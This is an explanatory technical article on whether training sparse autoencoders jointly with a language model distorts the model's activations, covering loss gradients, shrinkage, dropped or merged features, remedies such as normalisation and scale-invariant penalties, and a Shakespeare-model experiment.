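# Whether training sparse autoencoders alongside a model distorts the activations they measure

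## What changes when the autoencoder is trained together with the model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break the internal state of a language model into parts a person can inspect one at a time. They usually train it on a finished model whose weights no longer change, so the SAE cannot alter what it measures. A few researchers have trained the two together, using the SAE's errors to adjust both the SAE's weights and the model's. The model can then learn internal states that suit the SAE. Whether this counts as distortion depends on what the SAE computes, which weights its errors can affect, and what the researchers want to learn from it.

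### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. The model keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each block takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. An activation is the vector a model computes for a token at a given point in the network, and SAE researchers often take it from the residual stream just after a block. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes SAEs at all eight layers of a small GPT-2-style model, where each activation has 512 numbers.

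Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that single neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts, which is called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that the model tracks more features of the text than it has dimensions and gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of thousands of features must overlap, and each feature interferes a little with the others. This works only if few features are active at once, so the hypothesis already assumes sparsity in the model before anyone trains a sparse autoencoder.

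If the hypothesis holds, every activation $x$ is roughly a sum

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j\, g_j$$

where the $g_j$ are unknown feature directions and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any given token. Recovering the directions from a large sample of activations is a problem known as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is one way of attacking it.

### The autoencoder and its two scores

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long and mostly empty list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the two steps are

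$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are the SAE's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives that latent's direction. The columns together make up the dictionary, which has many more directions than the activation has numbers. The SAE for the small model above has 4,096 latents for 512 numbers, and the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million.

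Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of all the latents' strengths. This penalty pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be active, because a smaller value always lowers the penalty. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

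An SAE can lower its L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction by making its dictionary directions longer and its latents weaker by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding every direction at a fixed length. But a model trained jointly with the SAE can lower the penalty in a similar way, by shrinking its own activations.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by two numbers, L0 and the loss gap. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. The loss gap is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. Prediction loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. In a typical case, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported in its first progress update that an SAE on GPT-2 XL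 with an L0 of around 60 raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, a gap of 0.18.

Many papers instead report the "loss recovered", which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. This score tends to make an SAE look better than it is, and the plain gap, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, is harder to misread. Zeroing the activation in GPT-2 XL raises the loss above 10, so the SAE with a gap of 0.18 recovers about 97.5%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovers 98.2% on GPT-4, yet with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

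Both L0 and the loss gap depend on the model as well as the SAE. When the model is frozen, $H_{\text{orig}}$ is constant, so any improvement must come from a better SAE. When the model's weights can change, $H_{\text{orig}}$ changes too. The gap could then be small because the model has become worse at prediction, and L0 may be low because the activations have become simpler, so neither metric is enough to show that the SAE has improved.

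### Four ways to arrange the training

The model's weights are $\theta$ and the SAE's are $\varphi$. The activation depends on $\theta$, so the SAE's loss depends on both $\theta$ and $\varphi$, even if it is only used to train $\varphi$. Training computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The four arrangements differ in which losses' gradients are used to update $\theta$.

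| Arrangement | Losses that change the model | Losses that change the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc training | None; the model is finished | SAE losses |
| Simultaneous training with a stop-gradient | Prediction loss | SAE losses |
| Joint training | Prediction loss and SAE losses | SAE losses |
| Adapting the model to a frozen SAE | A loss on the model's outputs with the SAE inserted | None |

SAEs are normally trained post hoc. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes them in its background section as trained on large collections of activations "with the base model frozen". Because the model doesn't change, training the SAE can't distort its activations, and stored activations remain valid. The recipe in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore keeps 32 batches of activations in a buffer and shuffles them to make training steadier. If the model were still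 training, the stored activations would no longer match those it currently produces.

An SAE can be trained on a loss computed from the model's output without changing the model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model and train the SAE to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. The gradient passes back through the model's later layers to reach the SAE, but those layers' weights stay fixed. They worried that ordinary post-hoc SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about how the network computes. So even when the model is frozen and training the SAE can't change it, the dictionary may still describe it badly.

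**Simultaneous training with a stop-gradient** starts both networks together but keeps the SAE's losses away from the model. A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$, passes a value forward unchanged and treats it as a constant when gradients come back. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[x(\theta)],\, \varphi\big),$$

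and the second term contributes nothing to the gradient for $\theta$. At each step the model gets exactly the update it would have had with no SAE present. Given the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and the same random choices, it should finish identical to a control model, meaning one trained in the same way without the SAE losses. The SAE is worse off than in post-hoc training, since its training data keep shifting as the model learns. The model is untouched.

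That holds only if the stop-gradient covers both uses of the activation in the SAE loss, as the encoder's input and as the reconstruction target. *SAE++* (2026) describes a similar setup with two stacked SAEs, where the second takes the first one's dictionary directions as its data. In one variant, the stop-gradient covers only the reconstruction target, so gradients from the second SAE's losses still reach the first through the encoder input. Blocking them requires a stop-gradient there too. The same would be true if a language model replaced the first SAE.

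Even with a complete stop-gradient, an SAE can affect the model's training through gradient clipping if a programmer passes both networks' weights to one clipping call. Clipping is a common safeguard against unstable training that scales the gradient down when its overall size, or norm, exceeds a limit. For example, an SAE recipe that Anthropic's researchers published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025 clips the norm to 1. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes a single norm over all the gradients it receives. If that norm exceeds the limit, the code in Debian's copy of *clip_grad.py* multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the norm, so large SAE gradients can shrink the model's gradients.

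Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the model's gradient has norm 0.8 and the SAE's has norm 3. Alone, the model's gradient would pass unclipped. Together the norm is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.1$, so clipping cuts the model's gradient to about 0.26, a third of its original size, without changing its direction. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides by a running estimate of gradient size, so it would cancel a constant reduction. It won't cancel one that varies from batch to batch with the SAE's error, so some batches count for more than others. The model ends up with different weights from the control, although no SAE gradient reached it. Clipping the two networks separately removes the problem.

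Even with a stop-gradient, a bug in the SAE code can also change the model's activations. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, the usual way to write a stop-gradient, returns a tensor that shares its memory with the original. SAE code often rescales activations before encoding them. If it does this in place, it may also overwrite the activations that the model's next layer is about to read, which would look like an effect of the SAE on the model.

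**Joint training** drops the stop-gradient on purpose:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}\big(x(\theta),\, \varphi\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much prediction quality the model can give up for activations that are easier to encode. Lai and Heimersheim describe an experiment of this kind in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*. They trained a four-layer model with 64-number activations to predict the characters of Shakespeare's text, and put an SAE before and after every block. They divided the reconstruction error by the activations' magnitude to stop the model from lowering the error by shrinking its activations. They call the method regularisation, and they intended it to change the model. They describe the model as a toy, and the direct evidence on joint training generally comes from small models like it.

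In this set-up the SAE sits beside the model, and later layers still receive the full activation $x$, including whatever part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Joint training therefore differs from a sparse bottleneck, which is a layer built into the model that passes only the sparse code to later layers.

**Adapting the model to a frozen SAE** reverses the usual procedure, in which the SAE is fitted to the model. Researchers first train an SAE post-hoc and freeze it. They then insert its reconstructions into the model and fine-tune the model until its outputs are close to those of the original, often using low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. Only the model changes during this fine-tuning, but the activations the SAE reads need not change, because layers after the insertion point can learn to compensate for the SAE's errors.

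### Three meanings of "distort"

People who worry that joint training distorts activations may mean different things by "distorts", and evidence for one kind of distortion can be useless for assessing another.

In the most literal sense, joint training distorts the activations if they differ from those of a control model. With a non-negligible $\beta$ and no stop-gradient, they almost certainly will, because the SAE's losses change the weights that determine the activations. The size and kind of difference are more informative. Two ordinary models that start from different random weights also end up with different activations, so a raw difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much variation to expect anyway. A model could even rotate its whole residual stream, with every later layer rotated to match, and still compute exactly what it did before.

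A more worrying kind of distortion is that the jointly trained dictionary makes the model look easier to interpret than it is. A reader asked Lai and Heimersheim whether they had discarded the original SAE because it had "co-evolved" with the model and would seem more interpretable than it is. They replied that the original SAE was quite good, but that they had trained new ones to show that the model's weights had changed, which the original SAE's scores could not establish alone. Training a new SAE from scratch on the finished model is the obvious way to check whether a good fit is specific to the jointly trained SAE.

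Training a fresh dictionary is not a complete check. Lai and Heimersheim point out that a model could improve both L0 and the loss gap by combining several features into each latent, though they saw no sign of this in theirs. For example, a model that once used one direction for "city name" and another for "travel writing" might learn to write a single direction when both apply. One latent then replaces two, so L0 falls, but the latent is harder to describe. A fresh dictionary would very likely find the same merged direction, because the merging happened in the model's activations. Good scores from a fresh dictionary would therefore show that the activations really changed, but not whether they became easier to interpret.

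Finally, "distort" can mean that the model loses information or moves it to where the SAE doesn't capture it. Lost information should make the model's predictions worse, at least on text where it mattered, but moved information might not. The model could keep information in a very small component of the activation, which barely affects squared error but which a later layer can amplify and use. The model might also do part of a computation at a layer, or on a token, where the SAE losses have less effect. If an SAE reads only the output of one part of a block, information can bypass it through the residual stream. In each case, the SAE's scores could improve while it covers less of what the model does.

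An SAE trained jointly with a model may still describe that model very well, with few latents, a small loss gap, a fresh dictionary that agrees, and nothing hidden elsewhere. But the model was trained to be easy to describe. A researcher who found 2,000 tidy features in it could not infer that a model trained only to predict text has the same features, or that its features are as tidy. This is a serious limit for anyone using SAEs to learn how ordinary language models work. It matters much less for someone who intends to deploy the jointly trained model and monitor it with the SAE. They need to know whether the SAE misses or misdescribes anything in the deployed model, and the ordinary model is only a point of comparison.

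## How do the reconstruction and sparsity losses change the activations?

In joint training, the SAE's losses update the model's weights through their gradients with respect to the activation $x$. Training pushes $x$ against each gradient. For a ReLU SAE, these gradients are simple enough to derive by hand, and they imply several ways the activations could change. Few researchers have looked for these changes in a language model trained jointly with an SAE, so most observations come from related cases, such as models trained with a sparsity penalty but no SAE.

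### The push from each loss

Let $A$ be the set of latents that are above zero for a given activation. A small enough change in $x$ leaves this set the same, so the SAE acts as a linear function nearby. Let $W_A$ hold the encoder rows of the active latents, let $D_A$ hold their dictionary directions, and let $J = D_A W_A$. If $x$ moves by a small amount $\delta$, the reconstruction moves by $J\delta$ and the error $x - \hat{x}$ changes by $(I - J)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The gradient of the squared error is therefore

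$$\nabla_x \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 = 2(I - J)^\top (x - \hat{x}).$$

Multiplying this out gives two terms. The first, $2(x - \hat{x})$, arises because the activation is the reconstruction target, and it pushes the activation towards its reconstruction. The second, $-2J^\top(x - \hat{x})$, arises because the activation is also the encoder's input, and it pushes the activation in whatever direction brings the reconstruction closer to it.

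Along directions that the active latents already cover, the two parts tend to cancel. They cancel exactly if the active dictionary directions are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles) and the encoder has tied weights, meaning that it reads along the same directions the decoder writes. Moving $x$ along an active direction then moves $\hat{x}$ by the same amount, so the error stays the same and the reconstruction loss doesn't push the activation along that direction. The reconstruction can't match changes outside those directions, so the loss shrinks the part of the activation that the active latents can't express.

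The L1 penalty adds up the strengths of the active latents. Each strength is a linear function of $x$ whose slope is that latent's encoder row $w_i$, so

$$\nabla_x\, \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 = \lambda \sum_{i \in A} w_i.$$

The L1 penalty pushes the activation $x$ in the direction opposite to the encoder row of every active latent, equally hard whether the latent is strong or weak. With tied weights, this weakens each active feature. If the weights are untied, the model can also lower a latent by changing other components of $x$ that affect it. For example, if a latent's encoder row is $(1, -0.5)$, the penalty lowers the first coordinate of $x$ and raises the second, even if the feature lies entirely along the first.

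Neither formula gives the distance an activation will move, because the model computes $x$ from the input and its weights rather than storing it. Training updates the weights that produce $x$, using gradients summed over all the tokens in a batch. An update that lowers the loss on one token may raise it on another, and the prediction loss also changes the same weights. Blocks after the SAE receive no gradient from its losses, so they adapt to the changed activations only through the prediction loss.

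### How a weak feature disappears

Suppose an activation is made of two features with strengths 3 and 1, written as $(3, 1)$. The SAE has one latent for each feature, with orthonormal directions, tied weights and no biases. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction loss has no gradient. With $\lambda = 1$, the L1 gradient is $(1, 1)$. If training could move the activation freely, a step of size 0.1 would give $(2.9, 0.9)$, and ten steps would give $(2, 0)$, removing the weaker feature from the model. L0 would fall from 2 to 1, and the reconstruction would still be perfect.

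The prediction loss may prevent this. In the joint loss, $\beta$ multiplies the SAE's losses, so the L1 penalty pushes each feature toward zero with a gradient of size $\beta\lambda$. The weaker feature remains if the prediction loss pushes it back up at least that hard as its strength nears zero. If the feature helps prediction too little for that, the model loses it entirely.

Post-hoc training on the same activation gives a different result because the losses don't change the model. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* shows that, for a single feature, the penalty lowers the latent by the same amount whatever the feature's true strength. In the notation used here that amount is $\lambda/2$, so the best latents for $(3, 1)$ are 2.5 and 0.5. The SAE underestimates both features and would miss any feature weaker than 0.5, but the model's activation is still $(3, 1)$. The same post gives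 measurements of this effect for SAEs on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. At every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations.

In post-hoc training, the reconstruction loss limits how far the latents shrink, since lowering a latent too far leaves a large error against a fixed target. In joint training, the target $x$ can move. Suppose the encoder has biases of $-0.5$, so that its latents are 2.5 and 0.5 as in the post-hoc case. The error is now $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the reconstruction loss does not push on $x$, because lowering $x$ lowers $\hat{x}$ by the same amount. The L1 penalty can therefore keep pushing both features down. Once the second feature falls to 0.5, its latent switches off, and the reconstruction loss then pushes the feature towards zero. Together, the two losses shrink weak features, and only the prediction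 loss counteracts this.

TopK needs no L1 penalty, but it can still weaken features in joint training. With $k = 1$, the SAE reconstructs $(3, 1)$ as $(3, 0)$. The gradient of the squared error is $(0, 2)$, so each step of 0.1 removes a fifth of the second feature, and ten steps give about $(3, 0.11)$. The strong feature stays at 3, whereas L1 would shrink it. L1 also tends to delete weak features, but under TopK the push on a weak feature fades as the feature shrinks. A feature that helps prediction even slightly should therefore survive in the model at low strength, where the SAE leaves it out of the reconstruction.

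### Shrinking everything at once

The model can also lower the SAE's losses without losing any features. If the model multiplies every activation by a factor $c$ below one, and the SAE multiplies its biases by $c$ too, the same latents stay active. Each latent and each reconstruction is $c$ times as large, so the L1 penalty is multiplied by $c$ and the squared error by $c^2$. The relative error and L0 don't change.

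In most transformers, scaling the activations by $c$ would not change the prediction loss. Before each block processes its input, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activation's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, and that division cancels $c$. A model can therefore shrink its whole residual stream, by scaling down its token embeddings and each block's output weights, without changing any block's normalised input. If the model reuses its embeddings to produce the output, the last LayerNorm's adjustable gain can compensate for their smaller size. LayerNorm adds a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance before dividing, so the cancellation fails for very small activations. A model whose activations start with a variance near 1 could cut its squared error by a factor of thousands before reaching that point.

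Clustering researchers encountered this problem earlier. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) points out that training a representation and its clusters together on reconstruction error alone is meaningless, because mapping every input to the same constant vector minimizes the error. A language model can't do that, because it would lose all the information it needs for prediction. In *Deep k-Means*, Moradi Fard, Thonet and Gaussier (2018) describe a subtler version, in which the whole representation space shrinks while the network can still recover its inputs. They tried to prevent this with a penalty on large weights, saw no difference, and concluded that shrinking may not matter much in practice.

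That result is only weak reassurance for language models. In the autoencoders that Moradi Fard and colleagues trained, a smaller representation requires larger decoder weights, which the weight penalty discourages. In a language model, LayerNorm restores the scale without larger weights, so a penalty on large weights would favour shrinking the activations.

Shrinking the activations can also misleadingly improve L0. As activations get smaller, squared error falls faster than L1, so the sparsity penalty becomes relatively stronger. With $\lambda = 1$, an SAE drops features weaker than 0.5. Scaling $(3, 1)$ down to 40% gives $(1.2, 0.4)$, and the best SAE now leaves out the second feature. L0 falls from 2 to 1, although the model holds the same information. If the second feature matters for prediction, the loss gap should rise, because later layers rescale a reconstruction that lacks it.

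### Which remedies work?

The obvious remedy is to divide the SAE's losses by the size of the activation, but its effect depends on how the division is done. The table shows the effect of halving all activations and SAE biases, where $E$ is the squared error, $S$ is the L1 penalty including $\lambda$, and $N$ is the length of the activation.

| SAE loss | Reconstruction term | Sparsity term | Does the push to shrink remain? |
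|---|---|---|---|
| $E + S$ | Falls to a quarter | Halves | Yes |
| $E/N + S$ | Halves | Halves | Yes |
| $E/N^2 + S$ | Unchanged | Halves | Yes, from L1 |
| $E/N^2 + S/N$ | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
| $E/N^2 + S/N$, with $N$ detached | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| $E$ with TopK | Falls to a quarter | None | Yes |
| $E/N^2$ with TopK | Unchanged | None | No |

Dividing the squared error by the norm of the activations, as Lai and Heimersheim did, weakens the incentive to shrink them but doesn't remove it. Dividing by the squared norm removes the incentive from the reconstruction term, but the L1 term has to be normalized separately. TopK removes the L1 term but doesn't change the reconstruction term.

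Detaching the norm (putting a stop-gradient on $N$) leaves the loss value correct but makes its gradient wrong. Suppose $E = 1$ and $N^2 = 10$, so the reconstruction term $E/N^2$ is 0.1. Shrinking the activation by a tenth lowers $E$ to 0.81. With $N^2$ held at 10, the term would fall to 0.081, so the gradient favours shrinking. At the next step, the program recomputes $N^2$ as 8.1 and the term returns to 0.1. The activations can therefore keep shrinking while the loss curve stays flat, which makes the mistake hard to notice without plotting the norms.

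Common post-hoc practice can lead to the same mistake. For instance, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divides activations from Llama-3.1-8B by their mean norm before training its SAEs. This is harmless for a frozen model, whose mean norm never changes. In joint training, a mean norm measured at the start would soon be out of date and would not stop the activations from shrinking. Updating it during training without passing gradients through it is the detached case again. A safer design divides each activation $x$ by its own norm, passes gradients through the division, and uses the result as both the encoder's input and the reconstruction target. Changing the length of $x$ then has no effect on the SAE's losses, even if the SAE's biases stay fixed.

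Dividing the squared error by the squared norm creates the opposite incentive, because the model can reduce its relative error by making activations longer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding 1 to every number in an activation changes nothing for later layers. For example, an activation of 512 numbers that average zero might have a squared norm of 100 and a squared error of 10. Adding 1 to each number raises the squared norm to 612. The SAE can absorb the addition in its bias, so the squared error is still 10, but the relative error drops from 10% to 1.6%. Subtracting each activation's mean before passing it to the SAE prevents this. The problem doesn't arise in models that use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean.

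Another option is to replace L1 with a sparsity measure that ignores scale. Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, use the square of the L1 norm divided by the sum of squares. They applied it to a network's weights, but the same formula can score an SAE's latents:

$$H(z) = \frac{\left(\sum_i |z_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

The Hoyer-Square score is the squared sum of absolute values divided by the sum of squares. Like L0, it ranges from 1, when a single entry is active, to the total number of entries. Both $(3, 1)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ score 1.6, so shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't lower the score. Yang and colleagues show that lowering it shrinks entries below a threshold and enlarges those above it. The threshold is the sum of squares divided by the sum of absolute values, which for $(3, 1)$ is 2.5. The gradient there is $(-0.16, 0.48)$, perpendicular to $(3, 1)$,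 so training raises the first latent slightly and lowers the second. The model can also get a low score by making one latent very strong while others stay active. For example, $(100, 1)$ scores only 1.02 with two latents active.

Some recent work suggests that scale-invariant measures are practical. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses one because ordinary norm penalties cause "trivial shrinkage". *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a ratio of L1 to L2 norms to TopK SAEs for image encoders. It reports similar reconstruction and latents that are generally more specific to one concept, although specificity declined marginally for one encoder on ImageNet.

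*Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) tests penalties that do change the network computing the activations. It compares L1 with a scale-invariant loss in spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. As the L1 penalty grew, two of the component networks became almost inactive and contributed only a constant. The scale-invariant loss brought average activity below 5%, with a relative error of about 5%, and at the strongest setting tested with both losses, it had less activity and less error than L1. The results show that an activation penalty can silence parts of a network, but not how often this would happen in a language model, because these networks simulate physical systems and contain no SAE.

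### Dropping features

Even if scaling is controlled, the losses can still change which features the activation contains. The simplest change is to drop some. In the worked example, the weak feature is the one at risk. Rarity doesn't directly put a feature at risk, because a feature adds to these losses and helps prediction only on the tokens where it appears, so its frequency cancels out.

Rarity matters indirectly, because the dictionary has a limited number of latents and a rare feature is less likely to get one. Without a latent, the feature adds to the reconstruction error. The gradient shrinking a feature of strength 3 is then 6, compared with only 1 if the feature has a latent and $\lambda = 1$. Joint training could therefore remove rare features because the SAE failed to learn them, and the SAE's reconstruction score would improve as they disappeared.

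Measurements on frozen models are more complicated than this derivation. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* predicted that how often a feature fires would not affect how much an SAE under-reports it. But when the author fine-tuned the decoders without the sparsity penalty, the latents that fired most often needed the most upward rescaling, with a correlation of 0.79 between log frequency and rescaling. The calculation left out latents that almost never fired. So among features the SAE had learned, the frequent but weak ones were suppressed most.

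Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) made the nearest large-scale observation in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. To speed up computation, they trained language models with an L1 penalty on the neurons inside the feed-forward layers. They used no SAE, but their penalty reached the model's weights, as the sparsity loss does in joint training. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 911 to 29, out of 5,632. Shrinking can't explain this, because scaling a neuron's output doesn't make it zero. Most of the change came within the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps, so a penalty of this kind can shape a model before it has learned much.

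More than 30% of the neurons in that model became permanently inactive. When Cetin and colleagues reset the weights of dead neurons during training, almost all of them revived, but the final prediction loss stayed almost the same, at 2.298 against 2.297. Either the features those neurons would have carried were of little use or other neurons carried them.

TopK doesn't prevent neurons from dying either. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) compares it with L1 on images of simple shapes. On one dataset, 41.7% of neurons died under L1 and 34.4% under TopK. On another, 90.6% died under L1. The comparison somewhat unfairly favours TopK, because the L1 networks ended up much sparser, with over 99% of neurons inactive at a time compared with 90% under TopK.

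### Merging features that occur together

When two features often appear on the same tokens, representing them with one latent lowers the sparsity penalty. If their strengths are 3 and 1, separate latents have an L1 norm of 4, while a single latent pointing in their combined direction has a strength of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The single latent also lowers L0, but it reconstructs badly when one feature appears without the other.

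SAEs merge some features even when the model is frozen. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are underlying features mixes parts of correlated features together. They argue that the features in language models are almost certainly correlated and almost certainly outnumber an SAE's latents. In post-hoc training, this mixing affects the SAE's dictionary but not the model's activations.

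In joint training, the SAE's error of merging two features into one latent can spread to the model. Suppose the SAE has one latent for two features of equal strength, pointing halfway between them, and the model produces the first feature alone, $(1, 0)$. The SAE reconstructs this as $(0.5, 0.5)$. The reconstruction gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a step of 0.1 moves the activation to $(0.9, 0.1)$. The activation now contains a little of the second feature on a token where that feature doesn't apply. Unless the prediction loss depends on telling the two features apart, repeated steps would move the activation to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which the merged latent reconstructs exactly.

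The same mechanism could reinforce other quirks of the dictionary, such as feature absorption, which *A Is for Absorption* describes as latents failing to fire where they apparently should. So far, merging inside the model is only a prediction from the gradient.

### Rotating towards the dictionary

When an activation and a dictionary direction aren't aligned, joint training can move either one. How far each moves depends on their learning rates and on how strongly the prediction loss penalizes changes to the activation.

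When a model and an SAE are trained together, much of the adjustment might happen in the model rather than the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. The loss levelled off early, and the SAEs' dictionary directions stayed near their starting points. Those directions usually start out random, so if a jointly trained SAE is equally slow to move, the model may arrange its features around directions that the SAE got by chance. Another random start would then give the features different directions.

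Rotating the whole activation space would be harmless, but moving features relative to one another might not be. For instance, the SAE's losses could reward the model for separating two features whose directions overlap. Joint training would then make the activations actually easier to decompose, but different from the control model's.

Models can learn to work with directions that are fixed in advance. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) trained transformers with up to 1.3 billion parameters whose features had to pass through a fixed, pseudo-random dictionary. The models adapted to the dictionary, but they needed far more training compute than ordinary transformers. This design is a sparse bottleneck, so it puts more pressure on the model than an SAE trained alongside it would.

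### Moving information out of the SAE's reach

The model can also keep a feature but store it so weakly that missing it adds little to the squared error. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives an example with two directions that a model's output layer scales by 100 and by 1. Equal activation errors in the two directions then produce squared output errors in the ratio 10,000 to 1. If a jointly trained model stores a feature at a hundredth of its former strength, the SAE's squared error from missing that feature falls by a factor of 10,000, and a later layer can restore the feature to full strength by multiplying it by 100.

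A model could hide a few important features by storing them at very low strength, but probably not thousands, because a strong feature leaks into any direction that overlaps with its own. Suppose the model stores a feature at strength 0.01, and another feature of strength 3 has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with it. The leak is 0.15, which is 15 times the signal. To avoid this, the hidden feature must have a direction almost exactly perpendicular to every strong feature, and such directions are scarce. The weights that amplify it must also be large, which weight decay discourages.

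A model can avoid these limits by doing a computation after the layer that the SAE reads. Placing SAEs at every layer makes this harder, but training can still shift computation between layers. When Cetin and colleagues penalised all the feed-forward layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the number of active neurons peaked around layer 6, compared with around layer 13 in the model without the penalty.

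Activity can also concentrate on particular tokens. At the strongest penalty Cetin and colleagues tried, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, yet a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred. They interpret this as a "reallocation of capacity". Their results give no evidence of hidden information, since the penalty covered every layer and token. But an SAE could similarly have a low average L0 even if many latents are active on a few tokens, and the average wouldn't reveal those tokens.

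## Do the changes appear in an autoencoder trained afterwards?

Two groups have each trained a small language model with added components that encouraged sparsity, removed those components, and then trained a new SAE on the finished model. In both cases the new SAE scored better than one trained on an ordinary model. Only Lai and Heimersheim trained the model and SAEs jointly, letting the SAE losses change the model's weights. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) used temporary gates that switched off parts of the model, and its training involved no SAE.

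### A Shakespeare model trained with SAE losses

In the Shakespeare experiment of *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, the SAEs read five sites: the embeddings and the output of each of the four blocks. Lai and Heimersheim call $\lambda_i$ the regularisation coefficient of the $i$-th SAE, and if it multiplies both of that SAE's terms, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lambda_i\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\,i}_{\text{rec}}}{\lVert X_i\rVert} + \mathcal{L}^{\,i}_{\text{sparse}}\right).$$

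Here $L$ is the number of layers with an SAE, and $\lVert X_i\rVert$ is the length of the residual stream activations at layer $i$. Each layer has its own coefficient $\lambda_i$, which serves the same purpose as $\beta$ in the general formula for joint training.

During training they aimed for an L0 of about 10. They then set those SAEs aside and trained new ones with a range of settings on both the regularised models and control models. Each setting gives one L0 and one loss gap, and together these points show how the loss gap varies with sparsity. They averaged the results over ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

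Comparing whole curves also avoids most of the shrinkage problem. If joint training had only multiplied every activation by a factor $c$, this would affect a new SAE in the same way as changing its L1 coefficient from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/c$, which moves it to a different point on the same curve. A better curve therefore means that the activations also changed in some other way, unless the SAE's learning rate or starting weights suited one scale better than the other.

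At an L0 of around 50, five times the L0 used in training, the fresh SAEs had a smaller average loss gap on the regularised models at every layer. The benefit therefore wasn't confined to the sparsity level the models were trained with.

The improvement was less reliable at some layers. Lai and Heimersheim single out layer 3, where regularisation usually helped but occasionally produced an SAE worse than the control's. They don't explain why. This may be because the loss averages over the SAEs, so training can make activations harder to encode at one layer if that allows a larger gain elsewhere. Someone studying layer 3 of one particular model could not assume that joint training had helped.

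Researchers measure the ordinary loss gap by replacing activations at only one layer. Lai and Heimersheim also replaced them at every layer in the same pass, and called the resulting rise in loss the compound cross-entropy loss increase. In this test, the SAE at layer 2 reads an activation that the model has computed from layer 1's reconstruction, so its input already contains an error, which it may pass on or make worse. They plotted the compound increase against the L0 values summed over all layers, and the regularised models did better overall. Any trading between layers therefore did not cancel the gains. The compound test is also closer to how researchers use SAEs to trace a circuit, the chain of latents through which a model arrives at a prediction.

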